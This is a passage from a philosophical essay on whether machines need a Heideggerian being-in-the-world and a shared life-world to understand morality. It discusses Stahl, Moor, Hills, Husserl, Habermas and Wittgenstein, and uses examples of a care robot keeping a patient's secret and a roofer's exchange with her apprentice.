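# Being in the World and the Shared Life-World as Conditions for Moral Understanding in Machines

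## The claim, its source and the terms it uses

Some philosophers claim that a machine, like any agent, can understand moral matters only if it is in the world as human beings are and shares that world with others. They take their terms from phenomenology, a German tradition that describes experience as people live it. Being-in-the-world is Martin Heidegger's name for the human way of existing, in which people are always involved with things, tasks and other people rather than looking on from outside. A life-world is the everyday world that people take for granted together and that any statement or theory presupposes. If the claim is true, a computer could hold every book on ethics and still not understand why it is wrong to break a promise, because promises get their meaning from a life that the computer does not lead.

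The clearest statement of the claim in machine ethics is in Bernd Carsten Stahl's *Information, Ethics, and Computers* (2004). Stahl argues that the computers of his day processed data without grasping what the data meant. He says an agent must share a life-world with others to grasp meaning, and that it needs a body, emotions and the ability to meet the other participants in a discussion as an equal to acquire one. He states these requirements in one sentence of a seventeen-page paper and gives no separate argument for each. A few paragraphs later he writes only that emotions and equality with human beings may be necessary. He sees no reason in principle why a computer could never become a moral agent, but he thinks it will not happen soon.

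The idea is still applied to AI systems newer than the computers he had in mind. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) draws on being-in-the-world and on Heidegger's being-towards-death, which means living in view of one's own death. It suggests that AI systems may come to share human purposes reliably only if they too exist under conditions in which things matter to them.

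Whether the claim is right depends a good deal on what "understand", "moral agent" and "must" mean, and writers on the subject do not all use these terms in the same way.

### Machine ethics and moral agents

Machine ethics is the study of whether and how machines can make moral decisions themselves. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) distinguishes it from the rest of AI ethics because it treats machines as subjects rather than as objects that people use. For example, whether a hospital should buy a lifting robot is a question about use, while what the robot should do when a patient refuses to be lifted is a question for machine ethics. According to Noller's *Robots, Emotions, and Interobjectivity* (2024), the German philosopher Catrin Misselhorn also includes the question of whether anyone should build machines that make moral decisions.

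An artificial moral agent, which Stahl calls an "autonomous moral agent", is a machine that counts as a source of moral or immoral action in its own right. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020), a survey, reports that people in the field often use the term more loosely, for any machine with ethics in its programming. The survey also cites a much stricter definition by the philosopher Kenneth Himma, on which a moral agent can choose freely, deliberate about what it ought to do, and understand and correctly apply moral rules in the standard cases. Under Himma's definition, a machine that cannot understand moral rules is not a moral agent, however well it behaves, so Stahl's claim matters to anyone who accepts that definition. Müller doubts that the field has one consistent subject. He thinks that meeting the weak notions of a moral agent is not enough for a machine to have an ethics, and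 that the strong notions may describe nothing that exists.

The best-known classification of ethical agents comes from James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, who describes four kinds in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (2007). An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose actions do good or harm, whether or not anyone intended it. Robotic camel jockeys in Qatar are an example, because they reduce the demand for enslaved boys to ride the camels. Implicit ethical agents have safety or security built into their design, as when a cash machine checks the balance and pays out the right sum. An explicit ethical agent can identify the ethically important information in many different situations, work out what to do, and find a resolution when principles conflict. Moor regarded such machines as futuristic, so his example is an imaginary robot that distributes aid after a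 disaster like Hurricane Katrina and decides whom to help first. Full ethical agents, such as normal adult humans, can make ethical judgements across a similar range of situations and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity of mental states to be about something).

Moor wants machine ethics to aim at explicit ethical agents and leave full ones to speculation. Yet he already credits explicit agents with ethical understanding, and says that they would act "from" ethical principles and not merely "according to" them. So in his view a machine can have ethical understanding without consciousness, let alone a life-world. He points out that a chess program plays chess without being conscious, and that what matters is whether it gets the right information and processes it well. The comparison is of limited help because people want only good moves from a chess program,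 whereas Moor and the defenders of the life-world disagree about whether people want more than good decisions from a moral agent.

Moor concedes that robots without empathy would tend to overlook human needs, but he replies that they might learn about emotions by inference from a theory of what people need and how they behave when they need it. He is more worried that computers lack common-sense knowledge, which he calls probably the most serious objection to the whole project. This worry is close to Stahl's doubt that a computer can tell which facts of a situation matter.

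### A secret and a care robot

Suppose a care robot looks after an elderly woman at home. She is clear-headed and has told the robot not to let her family know that her cancer has come back. Her daughter then asks the robot how her mother is doing.

The robot suggests that the daughter ask her mother, which keeps the secret safe. This is acceptable behaviour, but a very simple machine could manage it. The manufacturer may have blocked every release of medical data, in which case the robot is only following a fixed rule, as a cash machine does.

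Giving a correct moral verdict is different from behaving well. A robot asked whether it would be wrong to tell the daughter may correctly answer that it would, perhaps by taking the answer from a list, and might still put the oncologist's appointment on the family calendar. The robot with the blocked data behaves well but has no verdict to offer. Stahl allows for this gap when he discusses the Moral Turing Test, which a machine passes if questioners cannot tell it from a human being in conversation about morality. He notes that passing would be little evidence of how the machine acts.

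Then there is the question whether the robot understands why it would be wrong to tell. Moral understanding is a grasp of why something is right or wrong that is good enough for judging new cases, and the fullest account of it comes from Alison Hills, an Oxford philosopher, who summarises it in *Moral Testimony* (2013). Let *p* be the proposition that it would be wrong to tell the daughter. Let *q* be the reason: the illness is the mother's own affair, and she has asked for silence. On Hills's account, the robot understands why *p* if it judges that *p*, judges that *q* is why *p*, and in the right sort of circumstances can

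1. follow someone else's explanation of why *p*;
2. explain why *p* in its own words;
3. conclude from *q* that *p*, or that probably *p*;
4. conclude in a similar case, from the reason *q′* that holds there, that *p′*;
5. supply *q* as the explanation when it starts from *p*;
6. supply *q′* as the explanation when it starts from *p′*.

The abilities that concern similar cases matter most. Suppose the woman's mind fails some months later and the law gives her daughter the power to decide about treatment. The daughter can hardly decide without knowing about the cancer. If the robot still keeps the secret from her, it was following a rule about secrets without ever understanding the rule's purpose.

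Understanding in this sense is factive: nobody can understand why *p* if *p* is false. It also seems to go beyond knowing why. A robot whose maker had stored *q* next to *p* might count as knowing why it should keep quiet, yet not know what to do when the case changed. Some philosophers reject the distinction and hold that understanding why is simply knowing why. Hills answers that people usually acquire understanding through practice rather than testimony, as they do when learning to swim. If this carries over to machines, a manufacturer cannot install moral understanding by storing verdicts, even with the reasons attached. Hills's account leaves open whether training a language model (an AI system that learns to predict text, usually with further training on human feedback) amounts to practice.

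Understanding matters even if the secret is safe either way, partly because it enables an agent to get other cases right. Hills also connects it with the moral worth of actions. She takes up Kant's two shopkeepers, who both give correct change, one from duty and the other from self-interest, and imagines another who gives correct change only because somebody told him it was right. She holds that he does the right thing, but that his action has no moral worth because he did not choose it for the reasons that make it right. The robot with a stored verdict is at best in the same position as this shopkeeper.

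Nothing on Hills's list concerns a body, an emotion or a shared world. This makes the list useful for judging machines, since we can look for the abilities on it without deciding in advance who can have them. Defenders of the life-world can argue either that no agent without a life-world could ever have these abilities in full, or that the list leaves something out.

*Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* makes an argument of the latter sort, though in a debate about people. It identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong, and objects that Hills's conception is too narrow to explain why first-personal experience matters for achieving it. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025) defends the more specific thought that people who have suffered a wrong gain a distinctive understanding of its wrongness. On this view, the care robot may lack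 something that the mother has, because nobody has betrayed its confidence. But this distinctive understanding need not be the only kind, and plenty of people who have never had a diagnosis leaked understand well enough why it would be wrong. Their understanding would help the defender of the life-world if it drew on other betrayals, but they may simply have thought about it.

Whether the robot understands morality does not settle who is to blame if it tells the daughter. A bright ten-year-old may understand why she should keep her grandmother's secret, but adults will still not hold her responsible as they would hold a nurse. Moor says that when a machine falls short of full ethical agency, people can hold it causally responsible and then repair it. Müller notes that responsibility for a car is already divided among its maker, its driver, the mechanic and the public authorities. Stahl says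 his argument has no bearing on whether computers should be subjects of responsibility, and adds that there may be good reasons to hold them responsible even if they are not moral agents.

Recent work on language models uses "moral competence" in a weaker and a stronger sense. Joshua May, a philosopher who worked with Google DeepMind researchers on how to test such models, distinguishes moral performance (appropriate outputs) from moral competence (appropriate outputs that rest on morally relevant considerations). "You can perform well but not understand," he told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. What he calls competence is close to what Hills calls understanding. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) considers a stronger sense of competence, which also includes motivation, responsibility and concern for others, and concludes that current models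 lack it. That may well be right, but it doesn't show whether they lack understanding, because a machine could fall short of this stronger standard only by lacking responsibility.

### How strong is the claim?

"An agent needs a life-world" could mean that it needs one to behave well. It could also mean that an agent without one might behave well but would not understand what it was doing. Or it could mean only that human beings come to understand morality by growing up in a shared world, and that other kinds of agent might come to understand it in other ways. Moor could accept this last reading without revising his paper.

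It is hard to tell which of these Stahl holds. His prediction that computers will fail the Moral Turing Test for some time to come is about performance, but his reason for it is that they do not understand the situations they would have to talk about. He argues that because humans gain this understanding through socialisation and learning, computers would have to go through a similar process. That follows only if no other process would work. He also allows that agents which have bodies and can learn might grasp the life-worlds of others without sharing them, which is a large concession because he has just made sharing a condition.

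The claim about behaviour is the easiest to test and to refute. A machine with no life-world would disprove it by behaving well across a wide enough range of situations. Conversation covers only part of that range. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026), whose overall assessment of the models is optimistic, cites work by Rezaei and colleagues in which moral competence in language did not carry over to norms in physical and social settings. Such failures support the claim only weakly, since a machine may fail because it lacks suitable training rather than a life-world.

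Evidence about understanding has to come from tests that vary the case and examine the model's reasons. May and his co-authors want to vary both details that matter morally and details that do not. For example, lying to one's spouse is usually wrong but usually fine if it protects a surprise party, while the day of the week makes no difference. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object to tests that only compare verdicts. They assess whether a model identifies the morally relevant features of a case, weighs them, attaches reasons to them, reaches a coherent judgement and notices when it needs more information. Good results would be evidence of the abilities on Hills's list, but they would not answer the objection that the list leaves out experience. A model may also imitate the surface of moral reasoning without any stable commitments underneath, which *Moral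 Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), following Haas and colleagues, calls the facsimile problem. Better tests can make imitation a less likely explanation, but whether an agent that passes them all could still fail to understand is a question for conceptual argument.

Descriptions of everyday life and of how children learn morality are most relevant to the claim about human beings. Even accurate ones cannot show that a machine has no other way to reach moral understanding. People with limited bodies, emotions or social contact provide more decisive evidence, because if even one person lacks one of Stahl's three requirements and still understands right and wrong, that requirement is not necessary. Such cases are less useful for showing that a requirement is necessary. Almost all of these people grew up among others, so even the most unusual case is little evidence about an agent that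 has never had a life-world.

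## How a shared world makes meaning and communication possible

The most influential description of everyday life in this debate is the first division of Heidegger's *Being and Time* (1927). Its subject is Dasein, his word for the kind of being that each of us is, one for whom its own existence is at issue. A person, unlike a stone, has to live in one way or another and cares how it turns out. Heidegger starts with someone at work, who is already dealing with things and knows her way around them, whereas philosophers since Descartes had mostly started with a mind that observes objects and then asked how it could know them.

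### The hammer and the house

A carpenter driving nails attends to the joint she is making, and the better the work goes, the less she notices her hammer. Heidegger calls a thing we encounter in this way, as something for doing a task, ready-to-hand. If she weighs the hammer and finds it is 600 grams, she is treating it as present-at-hand, an object with properties to inspect. Heidegger holds that we know a hammer best as the thing it is when we use it, and that looking at its shape, however closely, would not show us what it is for. Use has its own kind of sight, which he calls circumspection. The carpenter sees a nail starting to bend and changes her next blow, perhaps without thinking about angles.

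A thing is a tool only in relation to other things. A pen is for writing only where there is also ink, paper and a table, and Heidegger adds the lamp, the windows and the room. Someone who walks into a study first finds a room to work in, and only then the separate things in it. These connections also include materials and people. A shoemaker uses leather from animals that somebody raised, and cuts the shoe to fit a customer.

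People notice these connections mostly when something goes wrong, such as when the head of the hammer comes loose, the nails are missing, or a stack of boards stands in the way. When the nails are missing, the carpenter notices for the first time what they were for and what they went with, and she becomes aware of the whole workshop. She had relied on these connections all along, which is why the missing nails interrupt her work. Even a broken hammer is still a hammer that needs mending, rather than a bare lump of wood and steel.

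The connections also have a direction. In Heidegger's example, a hammer is for hammering, hammering is for fastening something, fastening it is for protection against bad weather, and that protection is for the sake of providing shelter for Dasein. The chain ends with a way for somebody to live, such as being someone who houses a family, rather than with another use. Heidegger calls this the "for-the-sake-of-which". It determines which of the things around a carpenter count as tools, materials or obstacles, even if she is not thinking of it and has never put it into words. In a murder trial, the same hammer is an exhibit, and the jurors care about the stain on its handle rather than its balance because they are there as jurors.

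Significance is the web of purposes and roles through which things have meaning for those who live among them. It gives structure to a world, in the sense of what somebody lives in (as in "the world of the theatre") rather than the sum of all objects. Heidegger thinks that language also depends on significance. People can mean something by the word "hammer" because hammers already have a place in what they do. He writes, "To significations, words accrue," and rejects the view that people start with bare words and then give them meanings.

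### Why significance is not value added to facts

On a rival account, the world consists of neutral things and people add the value. Descartes defined matter by length, breadth and depth alone, so even hardness was not part of what a body really is. To explain a hammer from this starting point, one would add qualities to the extended thing and then label the result "useful".

Heidegger objects that this gets the order of experience wrong. We see a door or a house straight away, and it takes readjustment to see a mere object. A person who only stares at a thing has stopped understanding it. He also thinks the added label explains nothing. If "useful" is one more property beside "heavy", the hammer is still an object with properties, and we have not learned what it means for a thing to be *for* something. Anyone who tries to rebuild the hammer from neutral features must also already know what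 a hammer is to tell which features to add.

The point about the order of experience is convincing, but it doesn't explain how experience comes about. A hammer reflects the same light to a carpenter and to a newborn baby, so the carpenter's brain must do something with that light before she sees a hammer. Heidegger could accept this, since he is describing what people encounter, not what causes them to encounter it. He even grants, for the moment, that nothing would be ready-to-hand unless something were present-at-hand, and asks whether it follows that readiness-to-hand rests on presence-at-hand.

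A defender of added value could also use more than the single label "useful". A long list of relations could record that hammers go with nails, nails with walls and walls with houses. Heidegger allows that significance can be treated formally, as a system of relations, but he says that this levels out what is distinctive about it and that the relations resist being turned into mathematical functions. He gives little argument for this, and many of the relations do look possible to write down. On his account, the list would still lack anyone for whom shelter is an issue. So if his description separates people from machines, the difference lies mainly in having such concerns, and much less in the relations among things.

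### Mood and understanding

In Heidegger's view, shelter can matter to the carpenter because she is always in some mood. By a mood he means a way of being open to the world in which some things already concern her, not an inner feeling that she projects onto her surroundings. His main example is fear. Only someone who can be afraid, or fearless, can find a thing threatening, and pure observation would never discover a threat, however deep it went. An instrument could record the crack in a beam, the load on it and the probability of collapse, but on this account the beam is dangerous only if a collapse would matter to somebody.

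People do not choose their moods, and they can master one mood only through another. They also discover through their moods that they are already in a situation they did not choose, which Heidegger calls thrownness. He admits that moods mislead people, as when a nervous carpenter sees rot in sound timber. But he denies that anyone could avoid these errors by getting rid of moods, because even a scientist looking at things theoretically is in a mood of calm.

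Heidegger uses "understanding" to mean something closer to ability than to knowledge. In everyday speech, a person who understands horses can manage them. Heidegger extends this sense from particular things to existence as a whole, so that what people understand first of all is how to be somebody, such as a carpenter, a neighbour or a daughter. To understand is to press ahead into such possibilities. This differs from making a plan, since most people are well into a way of life before they think about it.

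The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, best known for his criticism of AI, took understanding in this sense to be skilful know-how, which he thought was more basic than any knowledge people can state. Hooke (2023), in *Martin Heidegger's Concept of Understanding (Verstehen)*, argues against this reading. If understanding is successful action towards a goal, a machine that acts successfully enough will have it, and Hooke thinks recent and foreseeable developments in AI make this a real threat to Dreyfus's position. He adds that the reading leaves out Dasein's understanding of its own being.

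The text better supports the second complaint, because Heidegger says that, in the basic sense, we are competent at existing rather than at some particular thing. The first complaint does not show that Dreyfus is wrong, since perhaps a sufficiently skilful machine would understand. But it does bring out a choice between resting the case on know-how and resting it on self-understanding. Engineers can refute a claim about know-how by building a skilful enough robot. They can't refute a claim about self-understanding that way, but it is much harder to say what would count as evidence against it.

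### Other people

Heidegger claims that sharing a world with others belongs to human existence from the start, and he calls this being-with. Someone alone in a mountain hut can miss other people, which Heidegger takes to show that being alone is itself a way of being with them. Resto Quiñones, in *Do AIs Have Dasein?*, explains that being-with does not require nearness, perception or interaction. The owner of a pair of shoes is "with" a shoemaker they have never met, and someone who buys a fish at the market is with the fisher who caught it.

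Heidegger argues that empathy presupposes being-with and cannot produce it. He is rejecting the common philosophical view that each of us knows our own mind first and must then work out, by analogy or empathy, that other bodies have minds too. That view treats the other person as a duplicate of oneself, and he points out that nobody has shown that a relation to oneself could disclose another person *as* another. He also holds that being-with is part of what Dasein is, rather than the fact that other people exist. Hermits are therefore not counterexamples, but for the same reason studies of how infants learn about other people cannot straightforwardly confirm the claim.

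Usually these others are nobody in particular. One holds a fork in a certain way, one does not read over a stranger's shoulder, and one finds certain things shocking. Heidegger calls this "one" *das Man*, which his English translators render as "the 'they'". "The anyone" is perhaps better, because it includes each of us. The anyone is the public way of doing things, not a group, an average or a mind above individual minds. It structures the web of significance in which people find themselves, so what a hammer is for depends on what one does with hammers. Without it, nobody could pick up a stranger's tools and use them.

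However, Heidegger describes the anyone mostly as a danger. It suppresses whatever is exceptional, and it relieves people of responsibility for what they do, because no one in particular has to answer for what "everyone" does. The same shared norms that let people understand one another can therefore keep them from judging for themselves. It is a separate question whether his remarks on solicitude, people's concern for each other, provide an ethics that makes up for this.

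### Care and death

Care is the structure of a life in which things matter to the one living it, whether or not that individual is kind. Hooke notes that it consists of existence, facticity and fallenness. The carpenter is ahead of herself because she is working towards being someone who houses a family (existence). She does so in a town, a trade and a set of debts that were there before she made any choice (facticity). For most of the day, she is absorbed in her job and in doing things as people usually do them (fallenness). These aspects of a single life could not exist separately, so it is hard to see how an engineer could install them one at a time.

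Care has a limit, which Heidegger describes later in the book as being-towards-death, and which Resto Quiñones counts among the features that constitute Dasein. Death is a possibility that nobody can take over from another person or get round. It is certain to come, though no one knows when. One reason it belongs in the account is that choices in a finite life can bring permanent losses. If a carpenter and her family had endless time, she could neglect them for a century and make it up to them in the next. Not everything that can come to an end lives towards death, however. A lamp burns out, but burning out is not an issue for the lamp, and the same may be true of a computer that its owner can switch off.

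### From "Too heavy!" to a statement about weight

Heidegger thinks that philosophers of meaning are wrong to begin with statements such as "The hammer is heavy," because such statements develop out of practical work. A carpenter who picks up a hammer, finds that it doesn't suit the job and puts it aside has already taken it *as* too heavy, without saying anything. Next she might say "Too heavy!" or "Hand me the other hammer!" She says "The hammer is heavy" only when she stops and makes the hammer itself her topic, and a logician then reads the sentence as ascribing the property of heaviness to a thing. The sentence no longer contains the word "too", or any reference to the job, the other hammer or the arm that has to swing it. Heidegger places reports, descriptions and stories between the carpenter's wordless use of the hammer and the logician's reading, since they keep some of these connections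 and drop others.

Heidegger's account of interpretation applies to statements too. Anyone who interprets something already has a grasp of the whole to which it belongs, a point of view on it, and some concepts for describing it. A reader who appeals to what a text plainly says may find only what she had already assumed. Heidegger accepts that understanding is circular in this way. He thinks that people can test their assumptions against the things themselves, but that they cannot start without any.

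This is a good account of what a bare statement of weight leaves out, but people without practical experience can still understand the statement. An apprentice who has never lifted the hammer understands "too heavy", and astronomers understand statements about neutron stars, which nobody has handled. Heidegger himself says that people can pass a statement on to others who are not close enough to see the thing, and that even hearsay is directed towards the thing itself, although retelling may hide it again. Perhaps language as a whole depends on practice, while a single speaker can understand a great many sentences at second hand. The description of the workshop leaves open how many.

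On Heidegger's view, then, to communicate is to let somebody else see the thing with us. The carpenter's statement is about the hammer, not about an idea of the hammer in her head. She and her listener come to share an orientation towards the hammer, and they can do this because both already live in a world where hammers have a place. This differs from the common picture of communication, in which a speaker puts a thought into words and the listener recovers it. Heidegger uses "discourse" for the wider activity of articulating what is intelligible in the shared world, and he treats it as no less basic than mood and understanding. Discourse includes warning, refusing, consulting and pleading for someone, as well as listening and keeping silent.

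### The life-world in Husserl and Habermas

Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology and Heidegger's teacher, made the term "life-world" famous, mainly through *The Crisis of European Sciences*, which he wrote in the 1930s. He worried that the success of mathematical physics had led people to mistake its models for nature itself. He traces the perfect circles and planes of geometry back to the practical work of measuring land and smoothing surfaces. Galileo inherited geometry as a finished tool, and Husserl thinks scientists after Galileo forgot the world of ordinary experience from which science had started.

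Science still depends on the shared everyday world. Husserl's example is Einstein, who relied on the experiments of the physicist Albert Michelson. In doing so, Einstein treated Michelson, his apparatus and the room it stood in as ordinary people and things that anyone present could see. A physicist may conclude that tables are mostly empty space, but she has to trust her eyes when she reads a dial, and she trusts the colleague who says he has read it too. So she cannot use physics to dismiss everyday experience as a whole without undermining her own evidence.

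Capurro (1987), in *Technics, Ethics, and the Question of Phenomenology*, points out that Husserl's life-world has two sides. It is an open horizon of experience that comes before any science, and it can be treated as a formal structure that holds in advance of particular experiences. It is also a historical world that human beings have shaped, so it is always *our* life-world, and today it is full of science and technology. Newcomers such as immigrants and children regularly find their way into a historical life-world, but a being that lacked the formal structure of experience could not acquire it by being taught local customs.

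Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher and social theorist, took over the term "life-world" in *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981) and used it for a different purpose, to explain how people coordinate their actions by reaching an understanding rather than by threats, payment or deception. He argues that speakers can do this because they draw on a background they do not normally question. It consists of culture (a stock of shared knowledge and interpretations), society (the accepted orders that settle who belongs and who owes what to whom) and personality (the competences that enable someone to speak and act). Speakers also maintain this background by talking to one another, since this is how they pass on knowledge, renew their ties and bring up children who can take part (socialisation).

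Against this background, a speaker who aims at understanding raises three validity claims with every utterance: that what she says or presupposes is true, that she is right to say it given the norms that apply, and that she is sincere. Habermas's example is a professor who asks a student in a seminar to bring him a glass of water. The student can object that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before class ends, that he is not the professor's employee, or that the professor only wants to make him look bad. Habermas holds that understanding the request means knowing what would make it acceptable, and therefore how one might reasonably refuse it.

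### "Rain by four"

A roofer looks at her phone mid-morning and tells her apprentice, "Rain by four." He answers, "I'll skip lunch."

Taken by themselves, the forecast of rain at four and the reply "I'll skip lunch" have nothing to do with each other. The reply makes sense because both speakers know that the roof is open, that rain will ruin the ceilings below, and that they won't finish in time if they stop to eat. They also know that the apprentice has a right to his break, which makes his reply an offer rather than a report of what would happen anyway. He has heard her remark as a request, though she didn't ask for anything. Neither needs to say that "four" means this afternoon, or that the people downstairs want to stay dry.

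The apprentice could instead have disputed the truth of the forecast ("Mine says eight"), the roofer's right to ask this of him ("I worked through my break yesterday as well"), or her sincerity ("You just want to get home early"). Each reply would make sense as a response to three words about the weather, which is good evidence that she had raised the corresponding claims without stating them. Her claim that she may ask this of him concerns what people owe each other, so on Habermas's account moral questions arise even in ordinary talk.

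In Heidegger's terms, the roofer and the apprentice were already both occupied with the roof, and she turned his attention to a threat to it rather than transferring a piece of information from her mind to his. Rain is a threat rather than just water because somebody lives in the house.

### Where the three philosophers differ

Husserl, Heidegger and Habermas give different accounts of the life-world, though writers on machine ethics often use the term as if all three had described the same thing. Husserl starts from experience. He asks his readers to set aside the sciences, and eventually their belief that the world exists independently, so that they can study how consciousness gives the world its sense. Heidegger thinks this starts too late, because people must already be involved with things before they can observe them as objects. Habermas thinks both stay too close to the single subject,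 and starts instead from speakers who try to reach agreement.

Habermas and Heidegger also differ over how people can criticize their shared background. Habermas thinks speakers can argue about any part of it, though never the whole at once, and he regards it as progress when a society settles more questions this way and fewer by tradition. Heidegger has little faith in public discussion because he thinks publicness obscures everything and passes it off as familiar. In his account, people come to see clearly by breaking through the disguises of everyday life.

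These differences affect what a machine would need. On Husserl's account, it would need experience of its own, with a living body at the centre of that experience. On Heidegger's, it would need an existence that was at issue for it. Heidegger says very little about the body in *Being and Time*, where he sets it aside as a problem in its own right, so most of the argument for requiring a body has to come from elsewhere. On Habermas's account, a machine would have to raise validity claims, answer for them, and accept or reject those of others. Stahl asks for a body, emotions and equal standing in conversation. The body comes closest to Husserl, the emotions to Heidegger's moods, and the equal standing to Habermas. A reader could accept any one of these requirements and reject the others, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the rest.

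### The regress of rules

The roofer and her apprentice could not replace this background by spelling everything out, according to an argument that goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953).

1. To act on a rule, a person has to apply it to the case in hand.
2. If she needs a further rule to tell her how to apply the first, she has to apply that one as well.
3. The same holds for every rule after that, so if applying a rule always took another rule, she would never get as far as acting.
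4. People do act on rules.
5. So at some point they apply a rule without consulting another one.

Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Past 1000, the pupil writes 1004, 1008, 1012, and insists that he is going on in the same way. Everything he wrote earlier fits the rule his teacher intended, *f*(*n*) = 2*n*, but it fits equally well with a rule on which *f*(*n*) = 2*n* up to *n* = 500 and *f*(*n*) = 4*n* − 1000 after that. More examples would only move the problem further along the series, and an explanation in words would leave open how to apply the words. Wittgenstein says that when his justifications run out, he is inclined to reply, "This is simply what I do."

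The American philosopher John Searle extended the point from rules to literal meaning. If someone asks you to cut the grass and you stab it with a knife, you have not done what they asked. The same is true if they ask you to cut a cake and you run over it with a lawnmower. Yet "cut" has the same meaning in both requests. In *Intentionality* (1983), he concludes that every meaning and every belief depends on what he calls the Background, a set of abilities and ways of coping that are not beliefs or rules. AI researchers met a related regress when they tried to write rules for which facts are relevant.

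The argument is sound, but its conclusion is fairly modest. It shows that applying rules must depend on something other than consulting rules, and a computer satisfies this condition. A processor doesn't look up how to follow the instruction to add two numbers, because it is built to add them.

A follower of Wittgenstein will answer that this leaves out the difference between doing something and doing it correctly. A calculator with a damaged circuit may reliably give 5 for 2 + 2, and in its present state it is built to do so. We call the result wrong because we hold the calculator to our practice of adding. This is a strong reply, and it means that practice supplies the standard of correctness as well as stopping the regress. Philosophers still disagree about whether the practice must be shared. Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein makes the agreement of a community essential, while Gordon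 Baker and Peter Hacker held that a person who had always been alone on an island could follow rules, provided that there was a regular practice with room for mistakes.

Searle's view is a further difficulty for anyone who wants to argue from the regress to a shared world. He thinks that human beings acquire their Background by growing up among people and things. But he locates it in the brain, and he says that a brain in a vat with the same mental states would have the same Background, even if it had never met anybody. So one of the philosophers who did most to make the regress argument famous did not think that it established being-with. Neither he nor Wittgenstein concludes from it that anyone who follows rules must have moods or live in view of death.

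### What description can establish

Careful description is evidence because readers can check it against their own experience. Most readers of the hammer account will agree that they rarely see a neutral object and then add a use. This counts against any theory on which people understand their surroundings by drawing conclusions from neutral data, at least if the theory is about what people are aware of doing. The descriptions may still reflect where they were written. Heidegger admits that readiness-to-hand and equipment may not help in interpreting what he calls the "primitive world", so he was not sure that the workshop could serve as a model even for all human beings.

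A greater difficulty is that describing how people understand does not show how anything must understand. Blind people cross busy roads by listening, but someone who read only an accurate description of how sighted people watch the traffic as they cross might well conclude that crossing depends on sight. Ruling out other ways of crossing would take an argument about what crossing a road requires, which the description does not contain.

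Heidegger says that only Dasein can be meaningful or meaningless, and that all other entities are "unmeaning". If so, a machine can have no part in meaning unless it is Dasein. But he defines Dasein by its relation to its own existence rather than by its biology, which leaves open whether a machine could qualify.

Resto Quiñones tries to supply the missing argument. He says that Dasein requires being-with, and that being-with requires imitation, an idea he takes from the French theorist René Girard. To imitate something, one must be able to respond meaningfully to it as a thing that has shown itself. He claims that AI systems cannot do this, so they have no being-with and are not Dasein. The conclusion follows from the premises, but he supports the decisive premise, the one about AI systems, mainly by comparing showing something to an AI with trying to surprise a rock.

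Resto Quiñones also doubts that even a conscious AI could respond in meaningful ways, for example by answering a request with irony or finding a joke funny. Language models already produce ironic answers. He could reply that such answers mean nothing to the system that gives them, and he may be right. But his argument was supposed to prove this, and the description of the workshop does not prove it.

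## From a shared world to moral understanding

Even if people understand things only because they share a world, it takes a further argument to show that moral understanding depends on sharing one. *Being and Time* is not a work of ethics, and Heidegger insists in it that his account of everyday life is not meant as moral criticism. Nothing in his description of the workshop rules out a carpenter who knows her tools, her trade and her town very well and still cheats her customers, since a dishonest carpenter knows what a house is for as well as an honest one does.

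### Solicitude

*Being and Time* comes closest to ethics in a few pages on what Heidegger calls solicitude. This is his name for how people relate to one another as beings who, unlike the hammers they are concerned with, have concerns of their own. The German word, *Fürsorge*, ordinarily means looking after those in need, as a welfare office does. Heidegger stretches it to cover people who work against each other, do without each other or pass each other by, and he thinks most everyday dealings are of this indifferent sort. Even so, two strangers in a lift who do not matter to each other are related differently from the way their suitcases are, presumably because only the strangers could have mattered to each other.

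Positive solicitude has two extremes. Suppose a man has stopped opening the letters about his debts. His sister could take the letters, ring the creditors and arrange the repayments herself. Heidegger calls this leaping in. She takes over the man's care, and he either gets the matter back finished or is rid of it altogether. She may also come to dominate him without his noticing. Or she could go through the letters with him until he sees how he got into debt and what he can do about it, and then leave the decisions to him. Heidegger calls this leaping ahead, and says it gives a person's care back to him and helps him become free for it. Most of what people do for each other falls between these extremes.

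Heidegger distinguishes solicitude that leaps in and dominates from solicitude that leaps ahead and liberates, but this distinction doesn't separate right from wrong. Leaping ahead naturally seems better. Krahn, in *Heidegger with Dewey*, takes it as a model for teaching, and Obi (2019), in *Heidegger's Abyssal Ground of Ethics*, finds in it an ethics of freedom and responsibility. Yet someone who carries an unconscious neighbour out of a burning house is leaping in, and is right to do so. An old burglar might leap ahead of a young one by helping him see that burglary really is the life he wants, and we can object to that only if we already know what is wrong with burglary.

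A good helper must understand that the debts are the man's own to deal with, and the distinction does capture this. A care robot that made every decision for the woman it looked after would miss that the decisions were hers to make, even if it decided well.

### Why Heidegger wrote no ethics

In his "Letter on Humanism" (1946), Heidegger recalls that soon after *Being and Time* came out, a young friend asked him when he would write an ethics, and he explains why he never did. The Greek word *ethos*, from which "ethics" comes, originally meant the place where someone dwells. Heidegger concludes that thinking about how human beings dwell in the truth of being (roughly, the openness in which things show up and make sense) is already "originary ethics". He treats rules as secondary, and writes that binding directives have to come from being itself and that otherwise law is "merely something fabricated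 by human reason" (translation from *Pathmarks*).

Part of this is sensible, and O'Brien makes it concrete in *Heidegger on Ethics*. He grew up in a Catholic village in the west of Ireland, and he still makes the sign of the cross at church services without meaning to invoke God. He feels that the places of his childhood demand something of him, though he finds it hard to say what. Heidegger had distanced himself from Catholic dogma, but on hikes he still stopped at chapels to genuflect, explaining to a companion that "one must think historically." O'Brien takes him to mean that a community's shared sense of what matters gives commitments a hold on people that abstract commands lack.

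This may explain why people feel bound, but not whether they are right to. Wearing (2024) makes a more serious complaint in *Thinking Against Humanism*. He argues that Heidegger treats evil as a symptom of the modern age in the "history of Being", which shifts responsibility away from the people who do it. He adds that Heidegger disavows moral criticism and regards moral guilt as inappropriate. According to Wearing, Heidegger therefore gives up concepts and ways of seeing that people need to resist inhumanity in the ordinary sense of the word. If Wearing is right, the Letter does not help us get from a shared world to moral understanding, because it replaces questions about right and wrong with something else.

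### Olafson and Levinas

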